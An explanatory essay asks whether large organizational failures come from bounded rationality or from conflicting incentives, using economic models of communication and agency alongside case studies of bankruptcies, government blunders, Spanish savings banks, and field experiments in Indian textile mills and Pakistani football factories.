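# Are Large Organizational Failures Caused by Cognitive Limits or by Conflicting Incentives?

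## The two explanations and the tests that separate them

An organizational failure is a large, avoidable loss that results from how an organization decides or acts. A merger that destroys the value of both firms can be one, and so can a public computer system that nobody can use. Losses from bad luck or a changed market don't count, since even a well-managed maker of film cameras will shrink when its customers switch to phones. Economists and scholars of public administration have studied organizational failures since the mid-twentieth century. Most of their explanations are either that the people involved could not know, or could not work out, what to do, or that they knew well enough but had reasons to do something else.

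Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, organized a survey of organizational economics, the study of what goes on inside firms and agencies, around this division. On one side are cognitive explanations, which attribute a failure to bounded rationality, the limits on what people can know, attend to, compute and communicate even when they want the right outcome. On the other are incentive explanations, which start from people whose aims differ. Many of these involve an agency problem, in which a principal wants something done, but the agent who does it has different aims and uses information or discretion that the principal cannot fully check. Others involve political conflict, in which groups with a say in an organization compete over what it should do or how to build it.

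The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training, better data and clearer reporting help people who do not know what to do, but do little for people who know and prefer something else. Similarly, AI systems that advise institutions or run parts of them may directly relieve bounded rationality without resolving disputes over whose aims the institution should pursue.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart after a failure. Garicano and Rayo warn that hindsight can make a chance outcome look like a predictable blunder, and that anyone choosing cases can select those that suit a theory. They treat their own cases as parables, which seems right because a complicated disaster usually leaves enough evidence to support either explanation.

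### Shared goals, limited minds

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, gave the cognitive tradition its central idea in the 1940s and 1950s. He thought that real people cannot fully carry out any of the steps that decision-makers follow in textbook economics, which are listing every option, predicting the consequences of each and picking the best. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) quotes a 1987 definition by Simon in which the limits include having no complete ranking of the possible choices, thinking of only a small fraction of the relevant alternatives, and failing to foresee their consequences.

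People instead do what Simon called satisficing. They set a standard for what is good enough, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. The standard rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when the search drags on. The choice therefore depends heavily on the order of the search. A purchasing manager who needs delivery in ten days will stop at a supplier who promises nine, and never learn that the next one on the list charges half as much.

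Richard Cyert and James March extended the idea from individuals to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Nobody in a large company can solve its whole problem, so each department works on a piece. Sales staff promise many product variants at short notice to keep customers happy, while production staff schedule long runs of a few to keep unit costs down. Each decision makes sense for the department, but together they fill a warehouse with the wrong goods. Cyert and March also described the firm as a coalition whose members never quite agree, and thought that splitting up problems helps members avoid confronting their disagreements. Their book therefore only partly supports a purely cognitive account.

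Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s on, removes conflict by assuming that all members share one goal and differ only in what they have seen. Garicano and Prat (2011) set out the formal version in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*. Each member sees a partial signal of the state of the world and chooses an action by a rule that depends only on that signal. Everyone receives the same payoff, which depends on the true state and on all the actions together. Such a team still errs, because each member acts without knowing what the others saw.

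In a team, however, giving any member a more accurate signal never lowers the expected payoff, since that member could always ignore the improvement and follow the old rule. Garicano and Prat note that this does not always hold in games between players with different goals, where the others may act differently because one player knows more. Marschak and Radner left open the cost of information, which later economists addressed with models of limited time, vocabulary and expertise.

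Even the order in which well-meaning people check each other's work can determine which mistakes they make. Sah compares two arrangements of two managers. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of both, while in what Sah calls a polyarchy, either manager can approve it alone. If each manager approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and their errors are independent, the hierarchy accepts 49 percent of the good projects and 9 percent of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 91 percent of the good and 51 percent of the bad. An outsider who saw the hierarchy reject about half of its good projects might suspect that a manager was protecting their own position, even though both managers want only good projects.

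### Knowing better and doing otherwise

Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the incentive tradition's standard case in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). An owner who runs a company alone bears the full cost of whatever it spends on a nicer office. After selling 40 percent of the shares, the owner bears only 60 cents of each dollar and will want to spend more. Outside investors foresee this, so they pay less for the shares or spend money on monitoring the manager. Jensen and Meckling counted as agency costs what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains after both. Some loss always remains because eliminating it would cost more than it saves, so that part is not a failure.

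Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that hard-working agents can do as much damage as greedy or lazy ones. Garicano and Rayo explain that this multitasking problem arises because people must divide their effort between tasks, some of which are much easier to measure than others. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will drill pupils for the test, and may work longer hours than before even as the pupils become less curious. Garicano and Rayo find this pattern throughout the cases they survey, and think that when strong rewards cause trouble, it is usually because they work too well. This implies weakening the reward for the measured task whenever the unmeasured one matters.

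Public agencies add a complication because they rarely have a single principal. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis with three models. The first treats a government as one calculating person. The second, which owes much to Simon and to Cyert and March, treats it as a set of organizations running their standard routines. The third treats a decision as the outcome of bargaining between officials who hold different posts, see different stakes and have different amounts of influence. They may end up with a policy that none of them would have chosen alone.

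Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that public agencies are badly designed because their opponents help design them. A law that creates an agency needs votes, and opponents trade theirs for provisions that slow the agency down, such as extra appeals or divided authority. Supporters also weaken it. They know the other side may win the next election, so they write detailed rules to bind future officials, and the same rules make current officials less effective. In Moe's account, all this can happen without anyone miscalculating. An agency that falls short of its official mission may be doing exactly what some of its designers wanted, which makes it unclear whether to call the result a failure.

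### One symptom with two causes

Suppose two parts of an organization send each other crude messages and then make a poor joint decision. Two small models show how either a limited vocabulary or conflicting aims can produce this result.

Garicano and Rayo model the shortage of words. Each of two restaurants can run a local menu or adopt a common one. The local menus are worth v₁ and v₂, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the restaurant's own manager knows its value. The common menu is worth V to the two restaurants together if both adopt it, and a restaurant that adopts it alone earns nothing. If V is 1 and both managers care only about the total, they should adopt the common menu whenever v₁ + v₂ < 1.

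If the managers cannot talk, the best instruction is to always adopt the common menu or never adopt it, and either one yields 1 on average. Suppose instead that each manager can say "low" if the local menu is worth less than some cutoff w, and "high" otherwise, and they adopt the common menu only if both say "low". With probability w², they gain V and give up two local menus worth w together on average, so the expected total is 1 + w²V − w³. With V at 1, the best cutoff is two-thirds and the total is about 1.148. The total with full information would be about 1.167, so two words achieve eight-ninths of the possible gain from talking. Adding a third word, with cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.8, raises the total to 1.16.

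Communication can also do harm when it is misunderstood. Garicano and Rayo consider a manager who unknowingly hears the other's "high" as "low" and "low" as "high". Each restaurant then sometimes tries the common menu, but never at the same time. Expected output drops to about 0.78, which is lower than if the managers didn't communicate at all, even though both want the same thing.

The same model can include conflicting aims if each manager either keeps the earnings of the local menu or takes half of V from the common one. A manager whose local menu is worth more than one half will then refuse the common menu, however much the other restaurant would gain from it. Garicano and Rayo find that two words still help this pair, but that the pair does no better when both know everything than with two words.

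| What the managers can tell each other | Both care about the total | Each cares about own earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Two words | 1.148 | 1.125 |
| Three words | 1.160 | 1.125 |
| Everything | 1.167 | 1.125 |

In this example the managers' interests limit what they do with information. Interests can also limit what people are able to tell each other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this. An adviser knows the right budget for a project, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A minister sets the budget and wants it to match that number. The adviser wants it higher by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they want. The adviser's information is soft, meaning that the minister can't check it and must take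 the adviser's word. Information that the receiver can check is called hard.

If b is 0.1 and the minister believes whatever figure the adviser names, an adviser who knows that the right budget is 0.5 will name 0.6. Knowing this, the minister will subtract 0.1. The adviser will then add more, and exact figures will soon mean nothing. A coarse report can stay credible because it gives the adviser little room to exaggerate. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", with the line between them at t. The minister then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". For the adviser to report honestly, they must have no preference between the two words when the right budget is exactly t. The adviser's favorite budget, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the minister's two budgets, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

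When b is 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the minister sets 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The minister's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without a report. Once b reaches 1/4, the line hits zero, so "low" covers no cases and the adviser can't report anything informative.

A richer vocabulary does not help here. Dean (2017) shows in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that the ranges covered by neighboring messages must differ in length by four times the bias, so a large bias leaves room for only a few messages. Tang and Ogaku (2025), in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, restate the result that three messages are possible only if the bias, b, is below 1/12. At a bias of 0.1, the adviser can therefore convey only two messages' worth of information.

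Smaller differences of interest do help. Halving the bias to 0.05 makes a third message usable and reduces the error to about 0.016. At a bias of 0.1, the minister would do better to let the adviser decide, since the budget would then be off by 0.1 every time, a squared error of only 0.01. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general result that the number of usable messages has a maximum, which grows, under conditions met in the leading examples, as the two parties' preferences converge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such reports exist, and the theorem still holds.

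Garicano and Rayo apply the same logic to an office. A subordinate has good, bad or terrible news about a project, and the boss must decide whether to stop it. Suppose bad news means a one-in-four chance of success. A boss who gains 3 from success and 1 from stopping would rather stop. A subordinate who gains 6 from success and 1 from stopping would rather carry on, and so recommends stopping only when the news is terrible. The boss knows this but can do no better than follow the advice, so projects with bad news continue to the end.

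The outcome is different when information is hard, meaning that senders can prove what they know. Sobel describes a case where all senders want to look as good as possible. The sender with the best news proves it, the one with the next best then has reason to do the same, and so on, until anyone still silent is known to have the worst news. An audit can therefore succeed where longer reports would fail, because it makes information verifiable.

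### Four tests

The models suggest looking at what happens when something changes, because the symptom alone settles very little.

**One test is to supply knowledge while holding rewards fixed.** If people lacked a fact or a method, they should do better once they have it. This is hard to test in practice because new information often also reaches their superiors, who can use it to monitor them. Garicano and Rayo cite Thomas Hubbard's (2000) study of data recorders in trucks, which found that the recorders let firms match loads to trucks more efficiently and also let owners check how fast and how carefully the drivers drove. A clean test gives the knowledge to the people who act without telling their superiors anything new. If those people then don't use it, that is only limited evidence for an incentive explanation, since they may have misunderstood or disbelieved it.

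One test is to change rewards while holding knowledge fixed. A quick improvement suggests that people already knew what to do. Garicano and Rayo report an example from Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2007), who studied managers choosing workers. Managers on fixed wages favored workers with whom they had social ties, while managers on performance bonuses favored the most able workers, regardless of social ties, without having to be taught how to recognize them. Some improvements are harder to interpret, because a larger reward can also make people think harder or learn what they did not know. A null result may be more informative. Sah argues that beyond some moderate level, extra motivation may do little to improve people's decisions, so when errors persist despite generous rewards, bounded rationality becomes the better guess.

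**What insiders do with their own money, or when a new option appears, can indicate their beliefs and incentives.** An executive who assures shareholders that a project is sound but quietly sells every share the rules allow probably does not believe the assurance, while one who borrows to buy more probably does. Similarly, if staff have been paying too much because they knew of no cheaper supplier, they should switch when they learn of one. If they keep paying the old price, they may be benefiting from it. But people also sell shares for other reasons, such as to pay for a house, and some who buy are only overconfident. The evidence also covers only the people observed, who may not have made the decision.

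**One test is to observe a group with no conflicting interests.** If the failure occurs there too, conflict is not necessary for it. Sah argues that people would err even in organizations without conflicts, since otherwise the self-employed would never make a bad decision. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber (2003), cited by Garicano and Rayo, ran a laboratory version in which small groups developed their own shorthand for describing pictures and were then merged. Performance fell after the mergers, and participants tended to blame the members of the other group more than the clash of vocabularies. In a post-mortem, then, people may sincerely report a cognitive failure as a failure of goodwill. The test can show that bounded rationality is enough to cause a certain kind of failure, but not that it caused a particular one in an organization where interests did conflict.

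### Why the causes mix

Most agency problems arise only when the principal cannot see everything. If outside investors could watch every purchase and judge its worth, they would refuse to pay for a manager's grand office. An incentive explanation therefore usually depends on a cognitive limit, and better information can solve the problem if it reaches the principal in a form she can check.

Political conflict is the main exception. Garicano and Rayo trace incentive problems to imperfect commitment as well as to hidden information. Suppose a technology would raise a firm's total profit but end one department's privileged position. Everyone may already understand both effects, so more knowledge would not help. The others promise to compensate the department, but it blocks the change because it doubts that the promise will outlast its power.

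Interest can also shape belief. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read the file of a real injury lawsuit, predicted what the judge had awarded, and then tried to settle as plaintiff and defendant. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterward. The file and stakes were the same, and accurate predictions earned money, yet people who knew their side seem to have read the evidence in its favor. An official or banker in that position makes an honest mistake caused by self-interest. Their private investments would match their mistaken belief, so the own-money test would point to ignorance.

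The reverse inference is just as risky, because disagreement does not prove a conflict of interest. Sah gives the example of two eminent economists, Robert Solow and George Stigler, who could look at the same data on a narrow question and form markedly different opinions. Sah doubts that different objectives explain this.

Sometimes bounded rationality creates the conflict of incentives. A company splits its problem among departments because nobody can handle the whole, and gives each department a target so that someone can tell whether it is doing its job. The sales staff then have a reason to want short production runs, which the production staff have a reason to resist. An investigator who studies the company years later will correctly find an incentive problem, but the targets exist only because the people at the top could not follow everything themselves.

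The answer can therefore depend on whose decision is being explained. A trader who takes huge risks under a badly written bonus plan is responding to an incentive, but the directors who wrote the plan may not have foreseen what it would encourage. Garicano and Rayo decline to guess why the organizations in their cases adopted faulty structures because, they say, the evidence rarely shows much about what the designers were thinking.

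## What collections of bankruptcies and government blunders show

If conflicting incentives cause most large failures, we should see that in a large enough collection of failures. Garicano and Rayo's survey comes closest to such a collection. Four of its five main parts cover incentive problems, and the last covers bounded rationality.

The incentive cases include the FBI before September 11, 2001. A field agent could work on his own cases or help colleagues look for patterns that might point to a terrorist attack. The bureau had long let agents make this choice themselves, which suited ordinary crime-fighting, but Garicano and Rayo think this discretion was crucial to its failure before the attacks. They call this a multitasking problem, because it is easier to credit an agent with a solved case than with a shared insight. They classify the insurer AIG as a case of short-term rewards. An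 employee who sells insurance against a rare disaster brings in premiums every year the disaster doesn't happen and may earn bonuses on them, but the firm bears the loss when it does.

Hewlett-Packard is their example of a culture that resists change. The company had offered its workers autonomy and a job for life, and in return expected them to be open about their difficulties. When it moved into personal computers and printers, where low costs mattered more than invention, managers wanted to centralize control and end the job guarantee. Workers could not tell how much of this the market required and how much was an excuse to break a promise. Cooperation broke down, and some staff began feigning ignorance when executives asked them for something.

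The clearest cognitive case is from 1994, when American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone aboard. Nobody involved stood to gain from the mistake. The Army and the Air Force used the same acronyms for different zones and had not shared the codes that identify friendly aircraft. The pilots therefore met the helicopters in an unexpected place and got the wrong answer to an electronic query.

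The merger of the carmakers Daimler and Chrysler appears under both headings. Garicano and Rayo first blame the merged company for leaving too much authority with its divisions, so that it lost the savings from sharing parts. Later they describe a culture clash, in which German executives used to large staffs and modest salaries had trouble working with Americans used to small staffs and high salaries.

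### The ten largest bankruptcies

Authors can pick cases that suit their theory, so a referee suggested that Garicano and Rayo also look at the ten largest US bankruptcies between 1980 and 2014. They interpret those bankruptcies in a footnote.

| Firms | Garicano and Rayo's reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual, CIT Group, MF Global (finance) | Short-term rewards at the expense of survival | Whether the people taking the risks understood them |
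| WorldCom (telecoms), Conseco (insurance) | Empire building: managers expand a firm because they want to run a bigger one | Whether they believed the expansion would pay |
| General Motors, Chrysler | A mixture: poorly allocated authority, biased communication, resistance to change, incompatible codes | How much each cause contributed |
| Energy Future Holdings (electricity) | Wrong bets, with borrowed money, on rising gas prices | Whether this was an organizational failure at all |
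| Enron (energy trading) | Set aside as a criminal case | Whether the fraud was itself an agency problem |

Six of the ten failures on the list are attributed to incentives alone, and none to bounded rationality alone. But Garicano and Rayo warn that the list leaves out public agencies, has too many financial firms because of the 2008 crisis, and favors empire builders because only very large companies can appear on it.

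Some of the labels are also debatable. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, went to prison for accounting fraud, yet only Enron is labeled criminal. The buyers who took over Energy Future Holdings in 2007 expected natural gas to be expensive, but new drilling methods then made it cheap. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway lost heavily on the company's bonds, and the fact that a sophisticated investor made a similar mistake with its own money suggests an honest error or bad luck.

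A bonus also doesn't prove that a banker understood the danger. Citigroup nearly failed in 2008 with $45 billion in complex debt securities, and Garicano and Rayo quote a senior banker who thought that its chief executive, a lawyer, had no idea what these were. They use Citigroup as an example of missing talent. It is not on the list because it survived, but it could have been classified under either explanation.

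### Blunders in government

In *The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013), the British political scientists King and Crewe recount a dozen failed policies, drawing on interviews with insiders. They offer twelve types of explanation, divided into human errors and system failures. These appear in different combinations in each case, according to a review by Policy@Manchester (2013). Strategic Risk, a trade magazine, lists the human errors as groupthink, cultural disconnect, operational disconnect, intellectual prejudice and a preference for symbols over substance. The system failures include weak parliaments and the constant rotation of ministers.

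This split does not match the one between cognitive and incentive explanations. Most of the human errors are cognitive. Law Gazette cites Treasury officials who struggled to see a tax credit scheme as people on benefits would. Civil Service Quarterly's *The blunders* (2014), a review for British officials, describes small groups of like-minded people who never tested their shared assumptions on outsiders. A preference for symbols is more a matter of incentives, because a minister can gain from announcing an impressive scheme even if it later fails.

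Rapid turnover among ministers fits both explanations. A minister who moves on after two years has barely learned the job and will also be gone when the consequences appear. Fear among public servants fits both too. Croaking Cassandra's blog review *The Blunders of our Governments* (2015) mentions public servants who were afraid to ask questions or express doubt. They may know that a plan is bad, but their silence leaves the minister ignorant.

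One of King and Crewe's examples of cultural disconnect is the poll tax, a flat charge on most adults that replaced a local property tax in Britain in 1989 and 1990. It led to riots and mass refusal to pay. But the government had the relevant information, since Nigel Lawson, then the finance minister, had warned colleagues in writing in 1985 that the tax would be unworkable and politically disastrous. Margaret Thatcher and her allies may have disbelieved the warning, or they may have accepted the risk because they wanted the tax for other reasons, and the outcome is consistent with either explanation.

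Paul Light, a scholar of the US federal bureaucracy, listed 41 government failures from 2001 to 2014 in *A Cascade of Failures* (2014), a Brookings Institution paper. According to Downsizing Government's *Paul Light on Government Failure* (2014), he examined the reports on each failure, classified the mistakes, and found problems in both operations and oversight. Light groups the causes under policy, resources, structure, leadership and culture.

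None of these five categories separates ignorance from self-interest. For example, the list includes the veterans' health care scandal, in which hospital staff hid long waits for appointments to appear to meet a 14-day target. An investigator could put this under resources, because there were too few doctors, or under leadership or culture. An economist would probably call it a multitasking problem. Light's totals therefore don't measure how many failures either explanation accounts for.

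The totals also give every failure the same weight, though the list in Brookings' *Government Failures* runs from the September 11 attacks to a scandal over a conference of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. *Government Failures* also reports that failures increased dramatically under Presidents Bush and Obama. But Light drew his cases from heavily followed news stories, so a shift in public attention could also change the count.

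### What a list of failures leaves out

To learn whether groupthink causes blunders, one would need to know how often policies fail when like-minded groups design them and how often they fail when more varied groups do. Suppose like-minded groups design 90 of every 100 policies, and one policy in ten fails whoever designs it. Nine out of ten blunders would then come from like-minded groups, and a reader of the case histories would blame groupthink even though it made no difference. King and Crewe do discuss some successes, such as Britain's change to decimal currency, but a few examples are not enough to establish the failure rates. The same problem applies to Lawson's warning, because ministers also receive dire warnings about many policies that turn out well, and hardly anyone collects those warnings.

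If Britain's constitution made its governments unusually prone to blunders, countries with other constitutions should do better in the same policy areas. Jennings, Lodge and Ryan compared countries in *Comparing blunders in government* (2017) and found that the choice of policy instrument, administrative capacity and what they call hyper-excited politics contributed to blunders, but constitutional features did not. This counts against part of King and Crewe's case for system failure. Both cognitive limits and conflicting incentives remain possible explanations, because administrative capacity is largely a cognitive matter and hyper-excited politics is largely a matter of incentives.

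Hindsight causes a separate problem. Baruch Fischhoff, an American psychologist, showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think that outcome was more likely all along. His participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had learned an outcome rated it as more probable than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. An investigator who knows that a policy failed may mistake a reasonable gamble for stupidity or dishonesty. In an earlier version of their comparison, Jennings and Lodge (2015) note that studies of the British system and studies of cognitive bias both rely on judgments made after the event. King and Crewe guard against this a little by declining to judge the most recent policies.

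An investigator's theory also affects how they classify a failure. Garicano and Rayo trace the FBI's failure before September 11 to how it divided authority and rewarded effort, while the 9/11 Commission called a lack of imagination the most important failure. Garicano and Rayo's survey tilts toward incentives partly because it leaves out individual biases and groupthink, which King and Crewe put near the center of their account. King and Crewe start from a dictionary definition of a blunder as an error due to stupidity or carelessness. That definition leans toward cognitive explanations because it excludes cases where an official knowingly pursues a private aim at public expense.

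Political views also affect the list itself. Downsizing Government, a website that favors a smaller federal government, sees federal policies that distort the economy as a deeper fault in many of Light's 41 cases. Muhlhausen (2014) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, objected in *New Brookings Report on Government Failures Ignores Failed Social Programs* that Light had left out failed social programs.

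Such collections can still show that a mechanism exists. The helicopter case alone refutes the claim that every disaster requires a conflict of interest. But we can't use these collections to estimate how common each mechanism is, and Garicano and Rayo offer their cases only as parables.

### Spain's savings banks

A study of the *cajas*, Spain's savings banks, avoids one of these problems because it includes banks that did well. The cajas held about half of the Spanish banking market. They had no shareholders, and local governments, depositors, employees and founding bodies chose their boards. After a property bubble burst, 43 of the 45 cajas went through mergers or other restructuring between 2008 and 2012.

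In *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, Cuñat and Garicano (2010) tried to separate bad luck, bad incentives and ignorance. They compared the careers of the cajas' chairmen since 2001 with the share of each bank's loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly by July 2009, which averaged about 4 percent. After adjusting for bank size, this share was 0.96 percentage points higher where the chairman had no postgraduate education and 1.24 points higher where he had no banking experience. Garicano and Rayo put the combined difference at around 40 percent, but the total of 2.2 points is closer to half of the 4 percent average.

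Garicano and Rayo use a small model to explain why one person could matter so much. Suppose a bank has 20 loan officers, each with one problem to solve. Half the problems are simple and worth 1 each, and half are difficult and worth 3 each. Only an expert can solve the difficult ones, but an expert manager has time to guide the officers through all ten, so the bank produces 40. If the expert swaps places with one officer, the new manager's advice is useless, and the expert faces a difficult problem only half the time. Expected output drops to 11.5, even though everyone wants the bank to do well.

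Bad luck does not explain the pattern well, since it should affect banks regardless of their chairmen's education. Gambling does not explain it well either. If banks with less-educated chairmen had gambled, they should have earned more before the crash, but banks with better-educated chairmen earned higher returns in 2006. Gambling fits the results for chairmen who had held public office better. Their banks earned more in 2006 and had 0.82 points more bad loans in 2009, though both results are statistically weak and these banks did not lend noticeably more to real estate.

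Cuñat and Garicano conclude that the problem was a lack of professional skill rather than politicization. They point to the three Basque cajas, which lent cautiously even though their boards were full of politicians. Outside the Basque Country, however, cajas with more politicians on their boards had more bad loans. Cuñat and Garicano also left one bank, Caja Castilla-La Mancha, out of their main results on bad loans. It reported 17.3 percent, but the Bank of Spain had taken it over and it seemed to be using different accounting standards. Including it makes the effect of education statistically insignificant. Giving politicians the board seats meant for groups such as depositors and employees then also has a strongly negative effect, though that estimate rests on very few banks.

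Later work gives the cognitive explanation some support. García-Cestona and Sagarra (2022), in *Governance, human capital and politicisation of Spanish banks*, added commercial banks and found almost no sign that a chairman's political past affected performance. Longer experience inside the bank was associated with lower risk. During the crisis, so was a doctorate in business economics or a prestigious MBA. An ordinary degree in business or economics made no difference, which weakens the view that the chairmen's problem was a lack of basic financial knowledge. The study covers many of the same banks in the same crisis, so it is not an independent test.

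Four cajas in Andalusia help separate the effects of a chairman's knowledge from those of party politics. The last three chairmen of CajaSur were Catholic priests trained in theology, and 7.8 percent of its loans were bad. Unicaja's chairman had a doctorate in economics and had been a deputy minister in the regional government, and 2.9 percent of its loans were bad. Unicaja did better even though its chairman had political connections and CajaSur's did not. But four banks are far too few to settle the matter, and Cuñat and Garicano had no good measure of loans that a chairman might have approved as political favors.

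Most plausibly, ignorance explains much of the bad lending, and politics helps explain why chairmen who knew little about banking got the job. García-Cestona and Sagarra found that 48 percent of the cajas' chairmen had been political appointees, compared with 15 percent at commercial banks. Only 7.5 percent of the cajas' chairmen had worked at another bank, compared with 40 percent of the commercial banks' chairmen. Cuñat and Garicano themselves think that using the cajas to give politicians comfortable posts proved extremely costly.

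Even the appointments may have been partly a mistake. Santos (2014) argues that the property bubble hid both the bad loans and the flaws in how the cajas were governed, so parties could fill these posts for years without seeing the damage. The reforms that followed do not settle the question either. A senior Spanish official quoted in LSE's *Addressing significant hidden factor behind Spain's failed banks* credits the study with contributing to a move toward more professional and more independent boards. Such boards would help whether the problem was ignorance or politics.

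## Indian textile mills and Pakistani football makers: experiments on bad management

The figures on Spain's savings banks are hard to interpret because nobody assigned chairmen to banks at random. Researchers who study smaller decisions can run experiments in which they give some firms useful knowledge, or change what some workers earn, and compare the results with similar firms. Two teams of economists did this with manufacturers that were missing easy profits. Textile mills in India improved a great deal after consultants showed them how. Most football makers in Pakistan left a valuable invention unused, and several adopted it only after the researchers paid workers to show that it worked.

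### Free consulting for textile mills

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, offered free consulting to 66 textile firms near Mumbai. The 17 that agreed to take part ran 28 plants that wove cotton yarn into cloth. All 17 were family-owned, and each firm's managing director was its largest shareholder. The firms were big by Indian standards, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in sales. Even so, waste and tools often blocked the factory floors, and most plants stored yarn of different types and colors together without labels.

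A large international consulting firm listed 38 practices that are standard in almost all American, European and Japanese factories. They included maintaining machines regularly, sorting the yarn, meeting daily to review production, and setting prices by what each design costs to make. At the start, the plants used between 8 and 55 percent of them. Many collected information without using it. Of the plants about to get full help, 93 percent recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 percent checked the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way to analyze them and act on the results.

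The researchers randomly assigned 14 plants to full treatment and 6 to a control group. All 20 got a month of diagnosis, which ended with a detailed analysis of each plant's management and performance. The 14 treated plants then got four months of help carrying out the recommendations. For example, a consultant sat in on the new daily meetings for the first few weeks and helped the managers run them. The control plants learned something about what was wrong but got no such help fixing it.

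The treated plants went from using 26 percent of the practices to 63 percent, while the control plants gained about 12 percentage points. Defects in the treated plants fell by roughly half. The published version of *Does management matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) estimates a first-year productivity gain of 17 percent, up from 11 percent in the draft, and extra annual profit of about $325,000, up from about $230,000. The same consulting would have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates, so the firm could have earned the money back in about a year.

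Bloom and colleagues think the owners had not adopted these practices mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of target stock levels or standard operating procedures. Others didn't see the point of quality control, because their cloth was already as good as that of other local firms. Once owners had seen the practices work, they copied them to their other plants, where use rose by about 17 points. They would have been unlikely to do this if they had been avoiding the practices for some private reason.

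But the experiment did not hold rewards entirely fixed. The consultants' list included performance pay for workers and managers. Better records also helped owners monitor their plant managers, and owners then trusted them with more decisions about hiring, investment and pay. Some of the gain may therefore have come from easing an agency problem between owner and manager. This probably does not explain the early results, though. Quality began to improve about five weeks in, when firms were trying the easiest changes to quality control and inventory and had not yet turned to personnel management.

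The control group's small gain suggests that the owners needed more than a report. Many directors were skeptical at first, and the consultants had to win their confidence by getting results in one part of the factory. Doubt and lack of practical skill are cognitive limits too, but they take much more work to overcome than simple ignorance. The consultants spent an average of 733 hours on each treated plant and 225 hours on each control plant.

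Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the mills nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread within firms, but few had spread between firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were managers leaving and directors lacking time. Both fit a cognitive explanation, since departing managers can take their know-how with them and a director can attend to only so much. Some practices may also not have been worth keeping.

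### A better way to cut pentagons

The Pakistani city of Sialkot makes about 30 million footballs a year. The usual design has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Cutters waste only about 8 percent of a sheet on hexagons, which fit together without gaps, but even experienced cutters waste 20 to 24 percent on pentagons, which leave gaps.

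*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a die the research team invented that packs the pentagons more tightly, so that a cutter gets at least 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. The team had first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, without success. Then Eric Verhoogen, a team member, noticed a different cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. The team later found the same pattern in a 1990 mathematics paper and in Wikipedia's article on pentagons. None of the Sialkot factories they had visited was using it, so until then ignorance could explain most of the waste.

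For the median firm, the new die lowers the material cost of a pentagon by 6.76 percent. Pentagons account for about a third of the material, and material accounts for about 45 percent of the cost of a ball. The saving is therefore 0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45, or about 1 percent of total cost, which is two cents on a simple ball that costs $2.11 to make. Because profit margins are only about 8 percent, this small saving has a larger proportional effect on profits. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the median firm could raise its profits by about a tenth and recover the cost of switching in 43 days, even if cutting pentagons took twice as long.

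The cutters had less to gain, because more than 90 percent of the firms paid them by the piece, typically about a cent and a half per ball. In later tests, cutting a sheet of pentagons took about 27 percent longer with the new die. If pentagons take up a third of a cutter's time, each ball takes about 9 percent longer, and the cutter's hourly earnings fall by about 8 percent. An owner could make up this loss for less than a fifth of a cent per ball and keep the rest of the two cents. But cutters did not expect owners to do so, and they could not know how much the die would slow them down before trying it.

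In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and trained a cutter in each until he could get 272 pentagons from a sheet, which took no more than three sheets. They expected the die to catch on quickly and planned to study how it spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The researchers asked the others why, and 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. One of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, had ordered 32 of the new dies. Unlike nearly all its competitors, it paid workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

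The researchers then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded all of them about it and offered another demonstration. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also told the owner that piece rates gave workers a reason to resist the die. They offered one cutter at each of these firms $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the new die well. They included printers because the new pattern slightly changes their work too.

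Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. In the group with the bonus, eight firms accepted the offer and five adopted the die within six months. In the other group, no firm adopted it within six months, though one did later.

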